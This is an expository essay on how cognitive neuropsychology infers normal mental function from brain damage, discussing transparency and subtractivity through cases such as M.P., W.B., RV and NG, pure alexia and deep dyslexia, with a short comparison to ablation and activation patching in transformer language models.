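# Transparency and Subtractivity: Inferring Normal Function from Damage in Brains and Neural Networks

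## How damage is used to study normal function

Cognitive neuropsychology is a branch of psychology that studies people whose mental abilities have broken down, usually after a brain injury, to learn how the normal mind works. Damage to part of a brain or a network model is called a lesion. The field aims to describe a functional architecture, meaning a system's processing components, what they do, and how they are connected. Caramazza and Coltheart (2006), in *Cognitive Neuropsychology twenty years on*, separate the field from cognitive neuroscience, which studies the brain systems behind cognition. On their view, a neuropsychologist could draw a complete diagram of reading without saying where in the brain any of it happens. Researchers now use much the same method on artificial neural networks. They disable part of a network, record what goes wrong, and infer what that part normally does.

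### A patient who read "pint" to rhyme with "mint"

In April 1979 a motor vehicle hit a 59-year-old woman, known in the literature as M.P., and damaged much of her left temporal lobe. Her speech stayed fluent but had little content. Asked to match a spoken name to one of five pictures, she chose correctly on 12 of 40 trials, which is not reliably better than guessing.

M.P. could still read aloud, but she mispronounced many words with irregular spellings. Patterson and Behrmann (1997), in *Frequency and Consistency Effects in a Pure Surface Dyslexic Patient*, tested her on regular words such as "hint", which follow the usual English correspondence between spelling and sound, exception words such as "pint", which break it, and pronounceable nonwords such as "rint". On one set of matched items, she read all the regular words correctly and gave 90% of the nonwords a regular pronunciation, but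 she read only 38% of the exception words correctly. Nearly all her errors on exception words were regularisations, such as reading "pint" to rhyme with "mint" and "break" to rhyme with "speak". Psychologists call this disorder surface dyslexia. Coltheart, Masterson and colleagues, in *Surface dyslexia*, described two more patients with it, who read "steak" as "steek" and took the written word "soar" to mean a tool for cutting.

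M.P. cannot have remembered how to say the nonword "rint", so she must have worked out its sound from the letters, using a procedure that survived the accident. The same procedure, applied to "pint", produces exactly the mistake she made. Normal readers say "pint" correctly, so they must have something she had lost, most obviously a store of familiar words with their pronunciations. Normal reading therefore uses at least two procedures, a lexical one that looks up whole words and a nonlexical one that converts letters to sounds by rule. This is the dual-route model of reading. The accident damaged M.P.'s lexical procedure and spared the nonlexical one.

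Early dual-route theorists contrasted words with nonwords, but either procedure can read a regular word aloud. Testing the procedures separately requires exception words, which need the lexical procedure, and nonwords, which need the nonlexical one. According to *Modeling Reading*, a survey of the dual-route approach, Baron and Strawson first recognized this in 1976.

M.P.'s scores are an example of a dissociation, in which one ability is impaired while another is spared. A dissociation alone is weak evidence for separate components, because exception words may simply be harder, and a single reading system with a little damage might lose the hard items first. To test this, researchers usually look for a patient with the opposite pattern. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh summarise the case of W.B., whom Funnell described in 1983. W.B. read 93 of 100 nouns but only 2 of 20 nonwords,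 and he tended to read nonwords as real words that looked similar, such as "spoon" for "ploon". He could name letters but could not give their sounds. Together the two patients form a double dissociation, which difficulty alone cannot explain because exception words would have to be both harder and easier than nonwords.

Patterson and Behrmann do not accept the dual-route account of M.P.'s reading, although Behrmann had once favoured something close to it. In 1992 she and Bub attributed M.P.'s trouble to a loss of entries from a store of written words. The later experiment used three groups of exception words, which differed in how unusual each word was among words with similar spellings. "Pint" is pronounced differently from nearly all similar words, such as "hint", "mint" and "print". "Post" rhymes with "most" and "host" but not with "cost" and "lost". "Warm" breaks the general rule for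 the letter "a" but behaves like most other words that begin with "wa". If the surviving procedure applied fixed rules, M.P. should have done about equally badly on all three groups. She read 38% of the exception words correctly in the first, 57% in the second and 75% in the third, even though the words became less common on average from one group to the next. The last group had only 12 exception words, so its figure is rough. Her errors on regular words are harder to explain by fixed rules. She read "grove" to rhyme with "love", which no rule for regular spelling would produce.

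Patterson and Behrmann prefer the triangle model, in which one network converts the spelling of every letter string into sound. It does this more reliably for common words and for words pronounced like others with similar spellings. Word meaning gives extra support, which matters most for rare exceptions such as "pint". On this account, M.P. misread "pint" because she had lost that support, which fits her very poor comprehension. Patterson and Behrmann tested the idea on a network that Plaut and colleagues had trained with support from meaning. After they removed most of that support, the network correctly read 29%, 63% and 83% of the exception words in the same three groups.

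The match is close, but it does not rule out the dual-route model. In a computational version of that model, words that look alike partly activate one another in the lexical store, which could produce some sensitivity to neighbours, though its designers had not specified how much. The triangle model can also account for W.B., as a reader who relies on meaning and therefore fails on meaningless strings. Both theories include two sources of pronunciation but disagree about what each one does, and the double dissociation does not settle that disagreement.

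### From the diagram-makers to the single case

Researchers inferred normal function from brain damage long before the field had its name. In the nineteenth century Broca linked damage in the left frontal lobe to trouble producing language, and Wernicke linked damage in the left temporal lobe to trouble understanding it. Silveri (2025), in *Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology*, treats this pair of findings as the prototype of the double dissociation. Wernicke, Lichtheim, Bastian and others later drew the language system as boxes joined by arrows, and so became known as the "diagram-makers".

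Caramazza and Coltheart judge that the diagrams were a success, since current models of language look like elaborations of them. But the diagram-makers could not locate their boxes in the brain, and the neurologist Henry Head attacked the whole enterprise on that ground in 1926. Behaviourism had meanwhile turned psychologists away from inner processes. The field almost disappeared until the middle of the century, when psychologists again began to describe the mind as a system that processes information.

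Marshall and Newcombe revived the study of reading disorders with papers in 1966 and 1973, and Shallice and Warrington did the same for memory in 1970. The first conference on cognitive neuropsychology, held in Oxford in 1979, was on deep dyslexia, a disorder in which patients may read a word as another with a related meaning. A specialist journal followed in 1984 and an undergraduate textbook in 1986.

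The revived field came to rely on the single-case study, in which researchers test one patient at length and draw conclusions from that patient's scores alone. One reason was that the traditional categories kept turning out to include patients with different deficits. In the 1970s, researchers explained Broca's aphasia by damage to a single system for grammar, used both to build and to understand sentences. They then found patients who had trouble only with building sentences and others who had trouble only with understanding them. Even among patients who could not build sentences properly, some lost function words such as "the" and "of" but kept word endings, while others did the reverse. Averaging the scores of such patients might produce a profile that matched none of them.

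Caramazza and Coltheart calculate that if a mental system has n components and m pathways between them, and damage can strike each independently, there are 2^(n+m) possible patterns of impairment. With ten components and ten pathways, that is just over a million patterns, so by their formula the chance that the next patient matches the last is about one in a million. The formula treats all patterns as equally likely, but real lesions make some patterns more likely than others. Silveri notes that strokes tend to spare the tip of the left temporal lobe because of how blood reaches it, and that degenerative diseases damage particular networks, so patients with the same disease can form a reasonable group. Silveri agrees, however, that no two stroke patients have the same lesion.

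### What the method assumes

Conclusions about people in general need more than a patient's scores. McGeer (2007), in *Why neuroscience matters to cognitive neuropsychology*, sets out the assumptions that connect the two:

- Modularity: the mind consists of components that each do a particular job, and some of these contain smaller components in turn.
- Fractionation: the components are independent enough that damage can impair one and leave others working.
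- Universality: all people without brain damage have the same functional architecture for a given ability, so that M.P. and W.B. once read in the same way.
- Transparency: the damaged system is the normal system with a local change, so that its failures can lead back to the normal architecture.

Researchers often pair transparency with subtractivity, the assumption that damage can take components away but cannot add any. (McGeer uses "subtractivity" differently, as another word for fractionation.)

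Van Orden and colleagues, whose criticism McGeer discusses, argue that inferring normal function from dissociations is circular, because a researcher needs a theory of the components to decide whether a patient shows a pure dissociation, and then offers the dissociation as evidence for the theory. For example, some theorists regard deep dyslexia as a pure disorder that exposes one part of the reading system, while others regard it as a mixture of several disorders. Caramazza answers that observations depend on theory in every science, and that people should judge the method by whether it makes progress. McGeer replies that evidence about the brain could test the background assumptions, and that researchers who study only behaviour give up that test.

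The difficulty is greatest for transparency. Checking it for M.P. would require comparing her reading after the accident with her reading before it, which nobody had measured. Normal readers are a poor substitute. As a group they are slow to name words that are both rare and irregular, but Patterson and Behrmann cite a finding that only about half of individual readers show this effect, and nobody can say whether M.P. was one of them before her accident.

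### Lesions in a transformer

Comparing a damaged artificial network with an intact one is easy, because the researcher can keep an undamaged copy. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, twelve in a small model and more than a hundred in some large ones. A typical layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). For each token, an attention head combines information from that token and the ones before it, giving some tokens more weight than others. The MLP then transforms each token's vector separately.

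Attention heads and MLP layers each add their output to the token's vector rather than overwriting it, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and all of these outputs. Components in later layers take the stream as input, so a change to an early head alters what all of them receive.

At the end, the network converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. After the text "The keys to the cabinet", the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" measures how strongly the network favours the correct verb. A researcher can compare this logit difference before and after an intervention. The ratio of the two probabilities is e raised to the logit difference, so a difference of 3 means that "are" is about 20 times as probable as "is".

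Ablation replaces a component's output with a value that carries no information about the current input, such as zero or the component's average output. If ablating one head sharply reduces the logit difference, researchers usually infer that the head helps the network choose the verb.

Activation patching replaces a component's output on one input with its output on another. For example, a researcher might run a network on "The keys to the cabinet" but replace one attention head's output with its output on "The key to the cabinet". If the network becomes more likely to predict "is", the head presumably carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

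Researchers use ablation experiments to find a circuit, the set of components and connections that together produce a particular behaviour. The search for circuits is central to mechanistic interpretability, which He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) describe as an attempt to understand a network from its parts upwards. They list three assumptions behind it: that the basic units are features, which are patterns inside the network that a person can interpret; that the network's weights connect features into circuits; and that the same features and circuits recur in different models. The third assumption is similar to universality in neuropsychology. It matters less when studying one network, because the researcher can run the intact and ablated versions on the same sentence.

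Transparency can still fail when an undamaged copy is available for comparison. After an ablation, the later layers work on a residual stream that the intact network might never produce, much as M.P. read with a brain that had lost part of its language system and had had years to adjust. In both cases the observer records the behaviour of what is left and attributes the difference to what is missing, so it is uncertain how much the failure shows about the intact system.

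## What the two assumptions claim

The inference from damage to normal function rests on transparency and subtractivity. The neuropsychologist Alfonso Caramazza stated it most explicitly, in papers published in 1984, 1986 and 1992, and critics have mostly argued against his version.

### From impaired performance to the normal system

Caramazza (1992), in *Is Cognitive Neuropsychology Possible?*, used a short notation for the inference. P stands for normal performance, such as the scores of undamaged readers, and M for the normal cognitive system. P* stands for a patient's impaired performance and M* for the patient's damaged system. L is a functional lesion. An arrow means that researchers infer the item on its right from the item on its left:

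- P → M
- P* → M*
- M* = M + L
- therefore P* → M + L

A functional lesion is a change described in terms of what the system's components do. On the dual-route account, M.P.'s functional lesion is the loss of the procedure that looks up whole words, while her anatomical lesion is the damage to her left temporal lobe. Kosslyn and Intriligator (1992) spelled out the notation in *Is Cognitive Neuropsychology Plausible?* to criticise it. They explain that L carries an index whose values each refer to a different processing component.

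Researchers can observe only P and P*, so they have to propose M and L together. For example, a dual-route theorist proposes a normal system with two reading procedures and a lesion that removes one of them, then checks whether the remaining procedure would read "pint" to rhyme with "mint". The plus sign is slightly misleading, because L usually takes something away.

The notation by itself puts no limit on L. If L could be any change at all, the inference would fail, because some L would turn any theory of normal reading, however wrong, into a correct description of the patient. For example, W.B. could read words but not nonwords, which should refute the theory that normal readers have only letter-to-sound rules. A theorist could save that theory by claiming that the damage removed W.B.'s rules and gave him a store of whole words. This claim is absurd only because people assume that brain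 damage does not create such a store. Transparency and subtractivity state that assumption. With them, a patient's errors are evidence against a theory of normal reading if no removal or impairment of its parts would produce those errors.

### One assumption under several names

Caramazza defined transparency in *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems* (1986) as the claim that a patient's cognitive system is "fundamentally the same as that of a normal subject except for a 'local' modification". Using the old box-and-arrow diagrams, Coltheart defined subtractivity in *Assumptions and methods in cognitive neuropsychology* (2001) as the claim that damage can impair or delete existing boxes and arrows but "cannot introduce new ones".

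Caramazza's definition is about how far the damage reaches, while Coltheart's is about what damage can create. Fischer-Baum and Campana (2017), in *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology*, nevertheless treat the two as synonyms because both describe the patient as having the normal system with some pieces missing. They say Coltheart did the same that year. For most purposes the difference is harmless, because a researcher who relies on one definition nearly always needs the other as well.

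According to *Discovery Problem and Cognitive Neuropsychology*, Tim Shallice's version of subtractivity assumes that a lesion cannot add anything to normal processing and that its effect appears as an impairment on some task. The second assumption could fail while the first holds. A patient who has lost one component may still score normally on every test if another does the job nearly as well. Shallice also assumes that differences in mental resources among healthy people are much smaller than the differences a lesion causes. M.P.'s case depends on this too, because nobody measured her reading before the accident.

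Researchers who study children use a related assumption called residual normality, which is that atypical development can produce a selective deficit while the rest of the system develops normally. A child with a developmental disorder, such as a lifelong difficulty with reading, never had a complete normal system to damage. Residual normality is therefore a stronger assumption than transparency, because the unaffected parts must develop normally alongside a faulty or missing part, rather than only survive damage to it.

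Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith (2002), in *Are developmental disorders like cases of adult brain damage?*, tested residual normality in connectionist models, which are networks of simple units that learn by adjusting the connections between them. Levine, Regier and Solomon (2002) agree that the assumption did not hold in those simulations, and suggest that it may never have been fully viable. *How connectionist simulations fail to account for developmental disorders in children* (2002) argues instead that no evidence from any developmental disorder shows a final architecture fundamentally different from the normal one, and that the available evidence supports residual normality in both developmental and acquired disorders. A failure of residual normality in children would not refute transparency for someone like M.P., who had been reading for decades when a motor vehicle hit her.

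### Three claims inside the assumption

The phrase "the normal system with some pieces missing" contains three claims that can be true or false separately:

- Nothing new is added: the patient has no component or connection that the normal system lacks.
- The change stays local: the lesion impairs only the components and connections that it strikes, and the others keep their abilities.
- The surviving components work as before: each one does the same job as it did before the damage and has the same influence on what the patient says or does.

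This division of the claims is this reference's own, not Caramazza's or Coltheart's. Coltheart's definition explicitly includes the claim that nothing new is added. Caramazza used "local" to describe the reach of the damage, and he imagined transparency failing through changes in the surviving components. In *The logic of neuropsychological research and the problem of patient classification* (1984), he described a critic who holds that these components reorganise after damage, so that the processes behind the original ability "now work differently". That could happen without any new component being added.

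### Deleting one route from a reading model

A small version of the dual-route model shows how much each claim contributes. Its whole-word route produces no pronunciation for a nonword, while its letter-to-sound route produces one for any string of letters. If the routes disagree, the reader uses the whole-word route's pronunciation.

The model reads four test items: the regular word "hint", the nonword "rint", and the exception words "kind" and "pint". "Kind" rhymes with "find" and "mind", but no other word ending in "int" rhymes with "pint".

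The intact model reads all four items correctly. Without the letter-to-sound route, it still reads the three words correctly but gives no response to "rint", which is roughly the pattern of W.B. Without the whole-word route, it still reads "hint" and "rint" correctly, but "kind" now rhymes with "sinned" and "pint" with "mint", which is roughly the pattern of M.P. Both derivations depend on all three claims. The table shows what happens to a reader who has lost the whole-word route if one of the claims is false.

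| State of the reader | "hint" | "kind" | "pint" | "rint" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | right | right | right | right |
| Letter-to-sound route deleted, all claims true | right | right | right | no answer |
| Whole-word route deleted, all claims true | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| Whole-word route deleted, new procedure added | right | right | right | no answer |
| Whole-word route deleted, damage not local | right half the time | wrong | wrong | right half the time |
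| Whole-word route deleted, surviving route changed | right | right | wrong | right |

Suppose the patient learns a new procedure for checking her own reading. She sounds out the letters and asks herself whether the result is a word she knows from speech. If it is not, she tries another sound for the vowel, and she gives up if that fails too. She reads "hint" correctly on the first attempt and "kind" and "pint" on the second. "Rint" fails both times, so she says nothing. Her scores now match those of a patient who has lost the letter-to-sound route, although she depends on that route. A researcher who assumes that she has no new procedure will wrongly place the functional lesion in that route.

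If the damage is not local, the letter-to-sound route might lose signals from the destroyed area and fail half the time. The patient would then have trouble reading everything, especially exception words. A researcher who assumes locality has to conclude that the lesion damaged both routes. Someone who doubts that there are two routes could explain the same scores just by exception words being harder to read.

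In the last row, the surviving route has changed. After years of practice, the letter-to-sound route has learned that "ind" usually sounds as it does in "find", so the patient reads "kind" correctly but still misreads "pint". A researcher who assumes that the surviving route works as it did before the damage will conclude that the normal route uses groups of letters, when in this model it uses only single letters.

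Patterson and Behrmann took M.P.'s sensitivity to similarly spelled words as evidence about the procedure that normal readers use. But if her surviving procedure had changed since her accident in 1979, the pattern might reflect what she learned afterward. The network that reproduced her scores shows that a normal procedure of the kind they propose could produce the pattern, but it cannot show that M.P.'s procedure was still the normal one. A record of her reading soon after the accident would help distinguish these possibilities, because a learned change should grow with time.

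### Patient RV and the interconnected brain

Kosslyn and Intriligator call transparency "patently false" because most connections between areas of the cortex run in both directions, so damage to one area alters the input to many others. They also argue that processing in the brain is nonlinear, so the effect of losing two inputs need not equal the sum of the effects of losing each. A formula that describes the patient by adding L to M is therefore unlikely to be accurate.

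Evidence for the argument comes from a patient, RV, who had a lesion in the left frontal lobe. An MRI scan suggested that the lesion had cut into a bundle of fibres that supplies areas at the back of the left hemisphere. A PET scan, which measures how much energy brain tissue consumes, showed a large region of low activity in the left occipitotemporal area, far from the lesion. That area helps people recognise shapes. Neither the lesion nor its indirect effects had reached the parietal areas that register where things are.

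Kosslyn and colleagues showed RV shapes made by filling in cells of a four-by-five grid. In one task, he judged whether two shapes, shown one after the other, were the same. In the other, he only had to decide whether an X fell on or off the shape. In both tasks, RV took longer as the shapes became more complex, but the control subjects did not. When the experimenters removed the internal grid lines, the effect of complexity disappeared.

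Two further results count against the obvious explanation, which is that RV had a damaged component for detecting simple features such as lines and corners, and that the grid lines overloaded it. Removing the grid lines did not make RV faster overall at matching shapes, although a lighter load should have helped an overloaded component. Random marks scattered over shapes without a grid also added features to process, but they did not bring the complexity effect back. The effect appeared only when the lines formed an orderly set of cells.

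Kosslyn and Intriligator attribute the results to a shift between two processes. RV's intact parietal areas could encode a shape as a list of filled locations, and a longer list takes longer to encode. Healthy people have the same process, but they recognise the shape directly before the list is ready, so the list doesn't influence their answers. The damage had slowed RV's direct recognition so much that the list was ready first. He could encode the list only when a grid defined the locations, so the complexity effect appeared only when the grid lines were present. Kosslyn and Intriligator describe the deficit as reflecting a change in the system's "ecological balance".

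RV's case does not count against the first of the three claims, since both processes exist in healthy people. It is evidence against locality in the brain, because tissue far from the lesion had low activity. It counts most clearly against the claim that the surviving parts work as before. The process that encodes locations was undamaged and did the same computation, but it now determined RV's answers, which it had not done before the damage.

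Even so, a defender of transparency can accept nearly all of this. If the normal system M already contains two processes that race to supply an answer, slowing one lets the other win. The functional lesion L is then a single slowed process, and M + L yields RV's performance exactly. The two-process account is therefore itself an inference from a patient to a normal system, of the kind Caramazza defends. RV's results refute the simpler habit of treating every deficit as the missing contribution of a damaged part, and they show that M has to include the rules by which components compete. Kosslyn and Intriligator say that other accounts of the results are possible, and that they prefer theirs partly because it agrees with what is known about the brain. Brain scans helped them think of it, which supports using such evidence, but whether transparency is true is a separate question.

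### If damage creates new functions

Caramazza accepted that the method would fail if the surviving components reorganised wholesale. Studying patients would then be "irrelevant for the understanding of normal cognition", he wrote in 1984. He made the same point in 1992, writing that if brain damage created new functions, patients could not help to test theories of normal cognition, however detailed those theories were.

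Caramazza defends the method on pragmatic grounds. He argues that logic alone cannot decide whether patients reveal the normal system, so the method should be judged by whether it makes progress, and he thinks it has. Patients' deficits turn out to be specific and orderly, and studying the patterns has produced interesting results. He would expect neither if damage rebuilt the system arbitrarily. He also argues that many objections to the method apply to any science, since observations always allow more than one theory.

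Kosslyn and Intriligator reply that these are matters of degree. A person can slip and die in the shower or on a tightrope, they remark, but the tightrope is more dangerous. Physicists know what to measure in the particle tracks of a cloud chamber because they have a well-tested theory, while neuropsychologists are still trying to build theirs and may measure the wrong thing. A researcher who counts only errors would judge a patient healthy who makes none but takes ten times as long as other people. Caramazza and Hillis had inferred from errors that the mind represents verbs in a structure of their own. Kosslyn and Intriligator point out that this inference would have been in doubt if the patients had also been slow with nouns, which Caramazza and Hillis apparently did not check.

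They also question whether the method works. They say that few insights about normal cognition have come from patients alone, and that without explicit computational models or clear links to the brain, it is hard to tell when a theory has improved. Orderly deficits may not point to a shared component. Two abilities could fail together because both need a lot of activation, or because both rely on blood that flows through the same damaged area.

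The exchange is partly about what the method is supposed to achieve. Kosslyn and Intriligator distinguish a strong version, which infers the structure of normal processing from patients' behaviour alone, from a weak one, which uses patients to test theories that may have come from other sources. They reject the strong version as unlikely to succeed, accept the weak one, and claim that only the strong one needs transparency. That last claim is doubtful, because a theory of normal reading predicts nothing about a patient without an assumption about what damage does. A researcher who assumed that damage could have any effect could not use patients to reject a theory, so Caramazza's remark about new functions applies equally to the weak version.

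Their better answer is that any new function would have to develop from the parts that survive, and so would not be arbitrary. A computer model of the normal system could therefore help researchers work out which new functions a given lesion might produce. Kosslyn and colleagues had built a model of object recognition that researchers could damage to see the effects of cut connections and compensation. If such predictions were reliable, a patient with a new function could still provide evidence for or against a theory of the normal system. The researcher would be replacing the assumption that nothing is new with a specific theory of what is new, and would need evidence for that theory too.

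### The case of NG

Caramazza's main example in 1992 was NG, a left-handed woman with damage in the left hemisphere, including the white matter of the parietal lobe. NG made errors at the ends of words however they were presented. She missed the bottom letters of words printed vertically, the left-hand letters of words printed in mirror image, and the last letters of words spelled aloud to her. She also tended to make mistakes at the ends of words she wrote or spelled herself.

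Impaired vision on one side cannot explain this, because the neglected letters appeared in different places and sometimes were not visible at all. Caramazza concluded that normal readers form a representation of a word in which each letter's position is relative to the word, not to the eye or the page, and that NG's lesion had affected the right half of that representation.

Kosslyn and Intriligator propose that NG's problem lay in scanning. People read a word's letters from beginning to end, and the parietal lobes help to direct attention and estimate distances. If NG underestimated how far she had to scan, she would stop early and miss the end of the word, whatever its orientation. They suggest that she also scanned a mental image of each word before spelling it aloud or writing it. They add that she neglected the right half of some objects too, which suggests that the problem was not confined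 to words. They would have liked to know her response times, since a scanning problem might make her slower when the letters were further apart.

Caramazza's account explains NG's performance on all the word tasks by damage to one representation, while the scanning account requires NG to visualise words even in tasks that do not obviously call for it. But the scanning account uses processes supported by independent evidence, and it can be tested further. Both accounts assume transparency, since each describes NG as a normal reader with one impairment, and they differ on which representations and processes a normal reader has. So even if transparency holds, researchers may still have several candidates for M and L.

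### Whether the assumptions remain defensible

By 2017 critics had a new reason to doubt transparency, because scans of stroke patients often show activity in places where healthy people show little. Fischer-Baum and Campana answer that transparency is a claim about cognitive functions, and that a change in the brain does not prove a change in function, since a function might move to another region and work the same way. Only a patient who used a kind of processing that healthy people lack would clearly violate the assumption, and in their view no existing research had shown such a case. They consider the question especially serious for cognitive neuropsychology, because researchers who scan healthy brains also assume that people share one architecture made of separable components, but need no assumption about damage.

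Coltheart (2017), in *The assumptions of cognitive neuropsychology*, reviewed transparency together with fractionation, modularity and universality and concluded that all four were still defensible. Fischer-Baum and Campana make a similarly modest case, which strengthens Caramazza's pragmatic argument. They say that over thirty years, other methods have supported conclusions that researchers first drew from patients, which would be surprising if damage usually created new cognitive systems.

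Agreement between methods is better evidence for transparency than the orderliness of patients' deficits. Experiments on healthy people do not depend on transparency, so if they lead to the same theory as studies of patients, the assumption has passed a test it could have failed. The strength of that test depends on how often the methods disagreed, which cannot be learned from a list of successes. If experiments on healthy people have already shown that there are two reading routes, a patient adds little to the case for them. Patients are most useful when a theory rests on them alone, but such a theory lacks support from other methods, so researchers have to find out whether the patients' remaining abilities existed before the damage.

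## Spared and new processes in patients after damage

M.P. and W.B. could still read some things aloud, and the dual-route account treats what they kept as a working part of the normal reading system. But many patients improve in the months after a stroke, and some relearn skills they had lost. An ability that returns may depend on a part of the normal system that was there all along, on a normal process that has moved to another part of the brain, or on a process that healthy people do not have. Only the last would clearly violate subtractivity.

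### Four outcomes after the loss of a region

Fischer-Baum and Campana imagine a stroke that permanently destroys one brain region and ask what happens to its function. Their main example is the visual word form area, a patch towards the back of the underside of the left hemisphere that responds more strongly to written words than to other images. The matching patch in the right hemisphere responds more strongly to faces.

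In simple subtraction, damage removes a function and the other regions work exactly as they did before. The patient's brain scans may still change. If everyone has an efficient reading pathway in the left hemisphere and a poor one in the right, a patient who loses the left pathway will rely on the right one. The right hemisphere will then look unusually active, although nothing in it is new. Grafman called this effect "compensatory masquerade".

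In no-cost takeover, another region starts to perform the lost function, perhaps less efficiently, and keeps up its own work. This region is usually next to the lesion or in the matching place in the opposite hemisphere. In zero-sum takeover, the region's own work suffers. Something similar happens in healthy people. Dehaene and colleagues found in 2010 that the left-hemisphere patch readers use for words specialises in faces in people who cannot read, and gives up some of that role as they learn. The last possible outcome is a new kind of function, in which the patient reads again by a process that neither the lost region nor the surviving ones used before.

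Fischer-Baum and Campana keep two kinds of conclusion apart: what the components of reading are, and where in the brain they sit.

| Outcome | Conclusions about components | Conclusions about location |
|---|---|---|
| Simple subtraction | Hold | Hold, but a function with two normal sites requires researchers to analyse several regions together |
| No-cost takeover | Hold, if the patient still has some impairment | Go wrong: the lost region looks unnecessary, because patients without it keep the function |
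| Zero-sum takeover | Hold | Go wrong: researchers credit the lost region with the host's function as well |
| New kind of function | Fail | Fail |

A researcher who cares only about components could therefore ignore most of the changes that scans reveal. The third row is too generous, though, and the dispute over words and faces shows why.

### Reading letter by letter

Damage to the visual word form area or the fibres around it usually causes pure alexia, a reading disorder that largely spares speech and writing. Behrmann and Plaut (2012), in *Bilateral hemispheric representation of words and faces*, describe patients who read haltingly, one letter at a time, and take longer to read longer words. Some cannot read a word they wrote themselves a few minutes earlier, according to *An Eye Movement Study on the Role of the Visual Field Defect*. These patients can still spell, so they must know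 how words are spelled, but they have lost the quick way to get from the printed word to that knowledge.

Normal readers take in a familiar word as a whole, and its length makes little difference to them. The patients read differently, but they use abilities that literate adults already have. Anyone who can read can name the letters of "chair", and most people can recognise the word when someone spells it aloud. The patients combine these abilities because they have lost the faster procedure.

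Whether this counts as something new depends partly on how finely one divides the system. The imaginary patient who learned to check her own pronunciations also used old abilities in a new order, and her scores would have misled a researcher who didn't know she was doing this. In pure alexia, researchers know about the strategy because some patients say the letters out loud. They can therefore attribute the slow reading of long words to the strategy, rather than conclude that normal readers go letter by letter. The first of the three claims, that nothing new is added, holds if a component means a basic ability such as naming letters. The third claim fails because letter naming now determines what the patient says when reading, as the list of locations came to determine RV's answers.

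A temporary lesion can help separate the loss of a function from the adjustment to that loss. *Intracerebral Electrical Stimulation of the Left Occipito-Temporal Cortex Induces Pure Alexia* (Marchive, Angelini and colleagues, 2025) reports a person who developed pure alexia while electrodes stimulated that part of the brain. The brain has no time to reorganise during such a test, so the reading failure itself looks like simple subtraction. This single case cannot show how patients read months after a stroke, when they have had time to adjust.

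Later scans often show more activity in response to words in the right-hemisphere counterpart of the damaged area, in tissue beside the lesion, or both. Cohen and colleagues reported this in 2004 and took it as a sign that the lost function had moved. Others, including Behrmann, suggest that patients get better at using a right-hemisphere pathway they already had. The scans cannot show which view is correct, because extra activity on the right is compatible with all four outcomes.

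### Whether the right hemisphere helps or interferes

Extra activity may or may not be useful. The best evidence that it is comes from patients who have a second stroke on the other side of the brain. Barlow described such a case in 1877, and Basso and colleagues described two more in 1989. These patients had recovered some language after left-hemisphere damage, then lost much of it again when the right hemisphere was damaged too. Bartolomeo and colleagues reported in 1998 that a patient with pure alexia lost the remaining ability to read after a right-hemisphere lesion that mirrored the first.

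A second stroke might make any patient worse just by destroying more tissue. Magnetic stimulation is more selective. It sends brief pulses through the skull that can temporarily disrupt the cortex underneath. Behrmann and Plaut cite a patient, studied by Coslett and Monsul in 1994, whose recovered reading failed under stimulation of the right hemisphere but not of the left. The right hemisphere evidently contributed to the patient's reading, but these results cannot show when it acquired the ability, since disrupting the underlying tissue would stop either a dormant pathway or a relocated function from working.

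Naeser and colleagues obtained the opposite result in 2005. They applied slow magnetic pulses, which reduce activity, to part of the right-hemisphere counterpart of Broca's area in people with long-standing aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. The patients became better at naming pictures. According to *Taking Sides*, a 2015 review of brain stimulation after stroke, the treatment rests on the idea that the right hemisphere suppresses surviving language areas on the left, so reducing its activity lifts the suppression.

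The 2005 study was an open trial without a suitable control group, and later evidence is mixed. *Effect of Low-Frequency Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Naming Abilities*, a randomised trial of similar treatment soon after stroke, found no significant advantage over sham stimulation in naming, although both groups improved. *Repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation for post-stroke non-fluent aphasia*, a 2024 meta-analysis of randomised trials, found an overall benefit but excluded the Naeser group's studies because they lacked suitable controls. Even a benefit would not prove the suppression theory, because pulses to one area can alter activity in others.

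The two sets of results need not conflict. In *The right hemisphere is not unitary in its role in aphasia recovery* (2012), Turkeltaub and colleagues described a patient whose naming improved after magnetic stimulation of the right frontal lobe and worsened after a later stroke in the right hemisphere. The simplest explanation is that one part of the patient's right hemisphere hindered naming while another helped.

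Interference complicates inferring normal function from damage, although it requires no new component. If a stroke halves a patient's ability to name pictures and the right hemisphere then suppresses half of what is left, the patient will name a quarter as many pictures as before. A researcher who assumes that the surviving parts work as they did before the stroke will attribute the whole loss to the lesion and overestimate how much the damaged area contributes to naming.

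### Deep dyslexia and the wrong system

People with deep dyslexia, who may read "canary" as "parrot", generally cannot read nonwords and read concrete words better than abstract ones. Psychologists have usually tried to explain this pattern by assuming that the patients have lost several components of the normal reading system. In *Deep dyslexia is right-hemisphere reading* (2000), Coltheart instead argued that the patients' left-hemisphere reading system is too damaged to use and that they read with a different system in the right hemisphere.

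On this proposal, the patients may have nothing that healthy readers lack. If everyone has the right-hemisphere system but seldom uses it, the damage has only removed something, as subtractivity assumes. But the errors would then be evidence mainly about the right-hemisphere system, not the one that produces normal reading. A theorist who explained the response "parrot" by deleting boxes from the usual diagram would be describing the wrong system, even though subtractivity held. Caramazza's formula M + L still applies, but only if M includes both systems.

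The danger is that theorists can extend M, the model of normal function, to fit any patient. If a patient shows an unexpected ability, they can always say that healthy people have it too but never need it. This claim is informative only if someone finds the ability in people without brain damage, or at least rules out that it developed after the injury.

### Words and faces

Prosopagnosia is the loss of the ability to recognise faces, usually after damage to the right hemisphere or to both. Textbooks have long paired it with pure alexia as a double dissociation, which suggests that separate systems handle faces and words. Behrmann and Plaut tested both abilities in four patients with pure alexia and three with prosopagnosia, and measured speed as well as accuracy. None of the patients with pure alexia reported obvious trouble with faces, and scans showed their right hemispheres were structurally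 intact. But compared with matched controls, they had a mild but reliable deficit in recognising faces, as did the patients with prosopagnosia in recognising words.

Behrmann and Plaut conclude that both hemispheres represent both words and faces, with the left better suited to words and the right to faces. Damage to either hemisphere should then impair recognition of both, one more than the other.

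Fischer-Baum and Campana point out that zero-sum takeover would produce the same scores. Perhaps the left area normally handles only words and the right area only faces. After a stroke on the left, reading would move partly to the right area and crowd face recognition there, and the reverse would happen after a stroke on the right. The mild deficits would then be a side effect of recovery.

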